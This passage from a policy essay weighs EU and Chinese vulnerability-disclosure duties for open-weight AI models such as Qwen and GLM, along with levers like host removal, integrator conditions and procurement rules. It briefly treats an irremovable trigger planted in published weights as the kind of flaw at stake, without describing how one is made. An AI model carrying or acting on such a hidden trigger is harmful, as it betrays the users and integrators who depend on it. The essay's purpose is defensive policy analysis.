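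The reply is fair but incomplete, because the EU and Chinese duties cover different vulnerabilities. The EU duty applies only once somebody is exploiting a vulnerability, so at least one attacker already knows about it. China's applies to every vulnerability in the product, including those known only to the finder and the company. With ordinary software, the advantage of knowing about a vulnerability ends when users install the patch. With a trigger in published weights that nobody can remove, it could last as long as people use the model.

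The two laws may also interact in a way neither legislature planned. If both treat weights as software, from December 2027 a European manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in the copy of Qwen inside its product will have to report it to Alibaba, which will have to report it to the Chinese government.

Someone outside China who reports a flaw to a Chinese developer should therefore assume that the Chinese government will know within two days. Reporting still makes sense, because only the developer can investigate how the model was trained. But the finder should also tell a coordinator such as CERT/CC on the same day, so that defenders elsewhere can start work no later than the Chinese government.

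A finder in China has fewer choices. The rules forbid giving unpublished details to any foreign organisation except the product's provider, so the finder cannot send them to CERT/CC. The rules also generally forbid publication before the provider has a remedy, unless the finder consults the provider and the authorities assess the case. A deadline that requires publication after 45 days, even without a fix, would conflict with this rule.

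US export controls may make it harder for American researchers to report flaws to Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.AI. The company is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, and sharing unpublished technical information can count as an export. In 2019, FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, suspended Huawei's membership because of similar restrictions. An American who finds a flaw in one of Zhipu's models may want legal advice before sending the details.

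### Four levers over releasers abroad

The CRA and the AI Act apply to products and models offered in the EU, wherever their makers are based, but they are harder to enforce against makers with little business there. Alibaba sells cloud services and runs the shopping site AliExpress in Europe, so it has business there to protect. A small lab in Beijing or São Paulo that only uploads weights has little in Europe from which an authority could collect a fine. Authorities and buyers have four other ways to put pressure on such a lab.

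| Lever | What it can compel | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised representative | Documents, answers to authorities, a local address | Better communication; no fixes by itself |
| Removal from hosts | Withdrawal of a page, or a warning on it | Fewer downloads; occasionally a fix, if the releaser wants its page back |
| Conditions on integrators | Checks, workarounds and updates in finished products | Safer products; fixes to the model only if many integrators press for them |
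| Public procurement | Whatever terms the government sets for its suppliers | Fixes if the terms are open to all; fewer users if they are a ban |

An authorised representative is a person or company in the EU that acts for a maker abroad. The AI Act requires non-EU providers of general-purpose models to appoint one, but exempts providers of open-source models that pose no systemic risk. Under the CRA, the appointment is voluntary, and the manufacturer may not delegate its vulnerability handling to the representative. A representative can therefore forward a report about the clinic's model and supply paperwork, but cannot correct the weights. This would be a modest gain for an authority that now gets no answer.

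Removing a model from hosts takes effect faster. EU market surveillance law lets authorities order an online platform to remove a listing or display a warning when a product poses a serious risk and nothing else would work. Whether this power covers models depends on whether weights are a product, which is unsettled. If they are, a warning is usually better than removal for a flawed but popular model, because existing users will look at the page.

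Removing a model also leaves copies elsewhere. After 10a Labs collected its data, the second-largest repackager's account and models disappeared from Hugging Face. That repackager had published 936 of the 8,164 compressed copies in the study. The other 7,228 were in other accounts, and some models were also in separate registries. ModelScope, a platform that Alibaba runs, would be even harder for a European authority to reach.

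The duties could reach publishers known only by a username almost only through the host. The host cannot make them repair a model, but once a model passes a certain number of downloads, it can require a working contact address and take the model down if there isn't one. It can also put a warning on the page of every model that lists a flawed model as its starting point. These warnings would help even people who use copies without safeguards, since they don't want a stranger to hijack their model either.

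Conditions on integrators reach further, because a business that sells a product in the EU must comply wherever its model came from. Some people would put most of the duties on integrators anyway. But the conditions put little pressure on the releaser. Airbnb pays Alibaba nothing for Qwen, so it has no contract to enforce or payment to withhold. It could threaten to switch models, but switching can be slow. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take six months.

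Some large integrators may now be able to negotiate security terms with releasers. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) notes that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The committees present this as a danger, since a free model can become expensive once a company depends on it. But an integrator can also use the negotiations to ask for a security contact, advance notice of flaws and a support period.

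Governments can set conditions on what they buy without having jurisdiction over the releaser. A health service, for example, could buy letter-writing programs only if the model inside has a reporting address and a declared end of support. The House committees' 12 recommendations include a much blunter measure, a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

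A ban reduces the government's exposure, but it gives a Chinese releaser no reason to fix anything, because a corrected model would still be ineligible. The ban may still be justified by the committees' other concerns, such as dependence on China and hidden influence over a model's answers, which would remain even if Alibaba responded to vulnerability reports. A commentary from the think tank CNAS (2026) rejects both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks, and calls first for better evidence about them.

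Two other American proposals would help defenders without the releaser's cooperation. The committees want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. It is needed, according to their report, because companies can adapt and rename a model and pass it on without disclosing its origin. The list would let the clinic check whether a warning about a Chinese model applied to its own program. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would publicise the risks of Chinese open models while promoting American ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If that publicity named versions and workarounds, it would serve much the same purpose as an advisory the releaser had failed to write.

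### Would the duties only burden domestic releasers?

The obvious objection is that companies such as Mistral and Amazon would obey new duties while their foreign competitors ignored them. The careful releasers would then have higher costs, buyers would move to cheaper models, and more of the world's software would depend on unaccountable releasers. Gomes makes a similar argument against restricting weights and supports it mostly with evidence about hardware, which is far harder to move than weights. He cites one network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips despite US export controls.

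How serious this is depends on what the duties cost. In the earlier example of a company with ten model families under support, full repairs after one trigger took 76 times as many hours as testing and advisories alone. A company that can afford to train large models would barely notice the cost of advisories. But the cost of repairs could affect how many models it publishes, and a competitor that skipped repairs would gain a real advantage. The objection is therefore a good one against a broad duty to repair weights, but a weak one against a duty to answer reports and publish warnings.

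Supporters of the duties reply that buyers can spread a standard to places the law cannot reach. If European manufacturers need to show due diligence on every component, they will prefer models that come with a contact and a support period, and foreign releasers that want their business will offer both. Chinese releasers already seem to respond to what users abroad want, judging by Qwen 3's standard open-source licence and the staged release of GLM-5.3.

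But buyers have so far cared more about price and performance than security. The House committees found that American companies choose Chinese models for their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front. Montgomery favours a tougher policy on China, but the evidence that projects rarely replace a model once it works also supports his view. Buyers will probably demand vulnerability handling only if a law or a large customer holds them responsible for what is in their products.

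The EU's rules for manufacturers will do this from December 2027, whatever rules apply to releasers, so a duty on domestic releasers need not come first. If European buyers start asking every supplier for a reporting address and an end-of-support date, a domestic releaser that already provides them has an advantage over a foreign one that doesn't. This incentive would not extend to costly repairs, since few buyers will pay more for a model because its maker might one day retrain it. Anonymous uploaders have no customers to lose, so it would not affect them either.
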